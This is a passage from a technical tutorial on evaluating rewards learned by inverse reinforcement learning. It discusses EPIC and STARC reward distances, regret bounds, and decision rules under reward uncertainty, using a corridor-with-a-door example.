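In the second test, a program plans with the learned reward in the training environment and someone scores the result. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give an example of how this test can mislead. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

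A correct reward can also fail this test because the planner didn't find a good policy. To check for this, an engineer can score both the demonstrations and the planner's behaviour with the learned reward. If the demonstrations score higher, the planner missed a better policy. If the planner's behaviour scores higher but the person considers it worse, the reward is wrong.

With adversarial methods, the result also depends on which policy the engineer tests. Gleave and colleagues applied adversarial IRL with a state-only reward to a simulated maze. The policy that trained alongside the reward scored −5.43, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. A policy that trained from scratch on the finished reward scored only −27.3. The learned reward was probably reasonable only for the steps the first policy took. McKinney, Duan and colleagues call this a relearning failure in *On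 The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* and point out that many studies don't test for it.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

In simulations, where the true reward is known, researchers can compare it with the learned reward directly. Subtracting one from the other isn't enough, because rescaling and potential shaping change the numbers without changing the best policy. Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC, removes both in two steps:

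1. *Remove the potential.* Let m(s) be the average reward for a step from s, with the action and the next state drawn at random, and let M be the average of m over all states. The program replaces R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM. A high potential at s lowers the reward of every step that leaves s, so it also lowers m(s), and subtracting m(s) cancels it.
2. *Compare the results.* The program calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

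EPIC can detect reward differences that don't show up in the training environment. In one of Gleave and colleagues' grids, two rewards had the same best policy as long as every move succeeded, but the EPIC distance between them was 0.27. If moves could slip, one of the rewards made it worth taking a detour around a cliff.

The sample of steps has to cover the places where the rewards differ. To show this, the researchers built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one state, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward and the scores of policies trained from scratch in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Scores closer to zero are better.

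| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert's steps | Distance, both kinds | Score, original maze | Score, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
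| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Mirage looks perfect when tested only on the expert's steps, because the expert never goes near the false peak. IRL data usually consists of an expert's steps, so it has the same weakness.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that the regret is at most a multiple of the EPIC distance, even in environments with different dynamics. But with 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and uniform sampling, that multiple can reach 6.4 million times the typical size of the reward.

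Later distances take the dynamics into account. EPIC pairs states at random, so it also evaluates the learned reward on impossible steps. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that the learned reward is inaccurate on these steps because they are so unlike the training data. The inaccuracy doesn't matter for steps that will always be impossible, but the learner will use the inaccurate value for a step like the door once that step becomes possible.

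*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also removes the effect of redistribution, which moves reward between the outcomes of an action without changing its average. Suppose two reward functions both give 100 for a left turn that succeeds and −900 for one that stalls, which average to 0 if one left turn in ten stalls. One also adds 1 for turning left, and the other adds 1 for turning right. The large shared numbers make the two rewards almost perfectly correlated, so they would count as nearly equivalent under EPIC, although they favour opposite turns. STARC averages over outcomes before comparing the rewards, so the large numbers cancel.

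One version of STARC is easy to calculate for the corridor with the door. It takes each action's long-run value, assuming the agent acts at random afterwards, and subtracts the average value of the actions in the same state.

| Step | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ → s₁ | −0.03 | 0.13 |
| s₀ → dead end | −0.48 | −0.32 |
| s₀ → goal, through the door | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| s₁ → goal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| s₁ → dead end | −0.50 | −0.50 |

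The next step is to scale each column to length 1. Skalse and Abate use half the distance between the scaled columns as their measure, which is 0.20 here. Without the door, the columns are identical and the distance is 0. An engineer should therefore measure the distance using the dynamics of the environment where the robot will work.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, relative to the range of values that policies can reach. In almost 50,000 pairs of random rewards, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for STARC and 0.78 for EPIC. Unlike a distance, though, regret depends on which of the two rewards the learner wrongly uses. A learner that wrongly uses R′ loses 0.1 at the door, or 10% of the range under R, while one that wrongly uses R loses 0.4, or 44% of the range under R′.

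Distances estimated from samples can also be far too high. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale up to 2, although the correct distance was 0. The estimates still ranked five rewards in the expected order.

### When a low average error is not enough

Even a reward that is accurate on nearly every recorded step can lead to high regret. Suppose its average error is 0.001, and one kind of step makes up 1 in 10,000 recorded steps. All of the error could be on that kind of step, which would make its reward wrong by 10. If the reward is too high there, a planner will choose policies that take the step as often as possible.

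A low enough average error guarantees low regret if the data include every possible step. If each step makes up at least a fraction p of the data and the average error is ε, then the error on any single step is at most ε/p. The value of any policy is then wrong by at most ε/(p(1 − γ)), and the regret is at most twice that. With p = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.000005. The required error depends on the rarest step, so no fixed error is low enough for every data set. Bad steps tend to be rare because people avoid them when they demonstrate.

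Planning less thoroughly can help when the learned reward is imperfect. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* shows that in many environments, optimising an imperfect reward beyond some point lowers performance on the true reward. It proposes a rule for stopping early that provably avoids this decline.

### Testing in new environments

The strongest test is to plan with the learned reward in environments that weren't used for training and measure the regret there. Villin and colleagues use the largest loss across a set of environments, so that a good average can't hide a failure in one of them.

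Outside simulations, nobody knows the true reward, but the person can test the learned one by comparing the robot's behaviour in the new environment with an alternative. The test is useful only if the rewards that still fit the data lead to different actions in that environment, and the same is true of environments used for demonstrations.

Training also adds noise to this test. In the maze with the moved wall, the reward learned from comparisons led to a better score than the true reward did. A small difference in score therefore doesn't show that one reward is better than another.

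### Choosing at the door

A robot sometimes has to act while the correct reward is still uncertain. Suppose the learner is at s₀ and, after one comparison, assigns probability 0.84 to R. The table shows the regret of each action.

| Action | Regret if R is true | Regret if R′ is true | Expected regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 × 0.4 = 0.064 | 0.4 |
| Through s₁ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.84 × 0.1 = 0.084 | 0.1 |

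The learner could use any of three rules:

- *Pick one reward.* R is the more probable, so the learner takes the door. This rule ignores how much is at stake. It would also choose the door at a belief of 0.6, where the expected regret is 0.16 for the door and 0.06 for the other way.
- *Average.* The door has the lower expected regret, so the learner takes it. It would switch to s₁ if its belief in R fell below 0.8.
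- *Guard against the worst.* The learner goes through s₁, because it can lose at most 0.1 there. It would do the same if its belief in R were 0.999.

A learner can reduce its worst-case regret slightly further by randomizing its choice. If it takes the door one time in five, its average regret is 0.08 whichever reward is true.

It could also ask the person again before acting. Under the model that gave the belief of 0.84, a second comparison between the door and s₁ would reduce the expected regret from 0.064 to about 0.04, assuming that the second answer is independent of the first. Asking is worthwhile if the value of the person's time is less than this reduction, about 0.025.

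#### The missing common scale

All of these sums are valid only if one unit of R is worth as much to the person as one unit of R′, and behaviour doesn't show whether it is. An optimal person would act the same way if every number in R′ were twice as large, but the door's expected regret would then be 0.128, and averaging would favour s₁. Any factor above about 1.3 changes the choice. The cautious rule also depends on the scale. If the numbers in R′ were a fifth as large, choosing the door could lose at most 0.08, and the cautious rule would favour the door.

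A noisy person's mistakes don't reveal the scale either, because they show only how large the rewards are relative to the temperature β. The calculation that gave the belief of 0.84 used β = 0.2 under both rewards, which amounts to assuming a common scale. To find a common scale, the learner has to ask about a trade-off with something whose value doesn't depend on which reward is right, such as how many minutes of delay the person would accept to pass through s₁.

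### Averaging over every reward that fits

A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so minimizing the average regret over several rewards gives the same choice as planning with the average reward. The average reward at the door is 0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.92, which is higher than the 0.9 for walking, so the learner takes the door.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* extends this from two rewards to all the rewards that fit. Those rewards can be arbitrarily large, so someone has to choose a limit before averaging them. Researchers often restrict every reward to between −1 and 1 and treat all the rewards in that range as equally probable. The paper proves that this makes some policies more probable than others before the learner sees any data. Its method instead limits the long-run values of states and actions in a way that gives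 every policy the same weight in the original environment.

The average over the remaining set, or *centroid*, then has a simple formula for each demonstrator model:

- For an optimal person, the reward is 1 for the action they took in each state they visited and 0 for every other action there.
- For a noisily rational person in the maximum-entropy model, the reward is the logarithm of the action's probability, log π(a | s).

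Planning with either centroid gives an optimal policy in the original environment, and both are easy to estimate from demonstrations. But in a new environment, the learner mostly tries to repeat the person's actions. In the paper's test on a 10 × 10 grid where the effects of the movement actions had been reversed, the learner still favoured the actions the expert had taken.

Suppose the corridor's door was always there but locked, and someone now unlocks it. The person never tried it, so its centroid reward is 0, and the learner walks through s₁ even if the person cares only about the goal. Averaging can't reveal that the person would be just as happy to reach the goal another way. Fu and colleagues had already noticed that the logarithmic reward could fail in new environments, so they added assumptions to adversarial IRL.

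### Guarding against the worst

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, develop the cautious rule. Skalse and colleagues' test for harmful ambiguity only shows whether every reward that fits the data leads to the same result, while Lazzati and Metelli calculate how bad the result could be. For each possible decision, they find the largest loss under any reward that fits the data, then choose the decision for which that loss is smallest. If even this loss is too large, the learner needs more input or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

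In their example, a simulated person, Alice, values the balls, squares and triangles on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner had to estimate how much better Alice would consider always steering right than always steering left. The true answer was 0.39, but the rewards that fitted the learner's six pieces of information from demonstrations and comparisons gave answers from −0.62 to 1.02.

The cautious estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A reward picked arbitrarily from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The range includes zero, so the six inputs didn't establish which way Alice would rather steer. The learner could calculate this without being given the true answer, so it could detect that it needed more input.

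The same calculation applies to the door. The door is better than walking by 0.1 under R and worse by 0.4 under R′. The midpoint is −0.15, so the cautious learner walks. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm applies only to questions of how much better one policy is than another, and it needs a limit on the size of the rewards, which they set between 0 and 1.

### Planning for a known new environment

An engineer often knows where the robot will work and can record transitions there without an expert. The usual procedure is to estimate the reward from the demonstrations, then plan with it. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) solve the estimation and planning problems together.

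The first stage rarely fits the demonstrations perfectly. Suppose the true reward for a step is 1, but the program stops at 0.9. The usual procedure plans as if 0.9 were correct. The joint method uses the remaining mismatch in the first stage's equations to correct the plan for the missing 0.1. This removes most of the effect of a poor fit, but not the errors from estimating the dynamics with too little data.

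Hao and colleagues tested the methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight treatment combinations. They had 2,500 expert episodes from one version of the simulator and 25,000 ordinary episodes from another.

| | Reward first, then plan | Joint method | Joint method, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in the value of states | 83.4 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Squared error in the reward | 5.6 | 4.8 | 18.6 |
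| Regret | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

The joint method estimated the value of states far more accurately, which would help a doctor predict how well a patient would do. It hardly improved the treatment decisions, reducing regret by only about 2%. The second version had the least accurate reward but the same regret as the first, so the numerical error in a reward is a poor predictor of how much it worsens decisions.

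Both procedures also depend on an anchor, the reward for giving no treatment, which Hao and colleagues fix in advance. With unlimited data the two procedures arrive at the same answer, but if the anchor is wrong, they will both be wrong. A learner in the corridor would also be wrong if it fixed the reward for dead ends at 0 when the true reward was R′.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to ask for next |
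|---|---|---|
| Predictions of new demonstrations stop improving as data accumulate | a missing feature or a wrong demonstrator model | what the person was paying attention to, then a feature trace |
| A policy trained from scratch scores well on the learned reward but looks bad to the person | a reward that is too high for steps the demonstrations don't cover | a comparison between the robot's trajectory and a demonstration, or a critique |
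| Two rewards that fit equally well recommend different actions in a new environment | ambiguity that the old environment can't resolve | a demonstration or comparison in the new environment |
| The robot goes out of its way to pass through a subgoal | a bonus for a place that is only on the way | whether the person would take a route that avoids it |
| Averaging and caution lead to different actions | too little evidence for a decision with unequal stakes | a comparison of those two actions |
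| Rescaling one of the remaining rewards changes the decision | no common scale | how much of something measurable, such as time, the person would give up |
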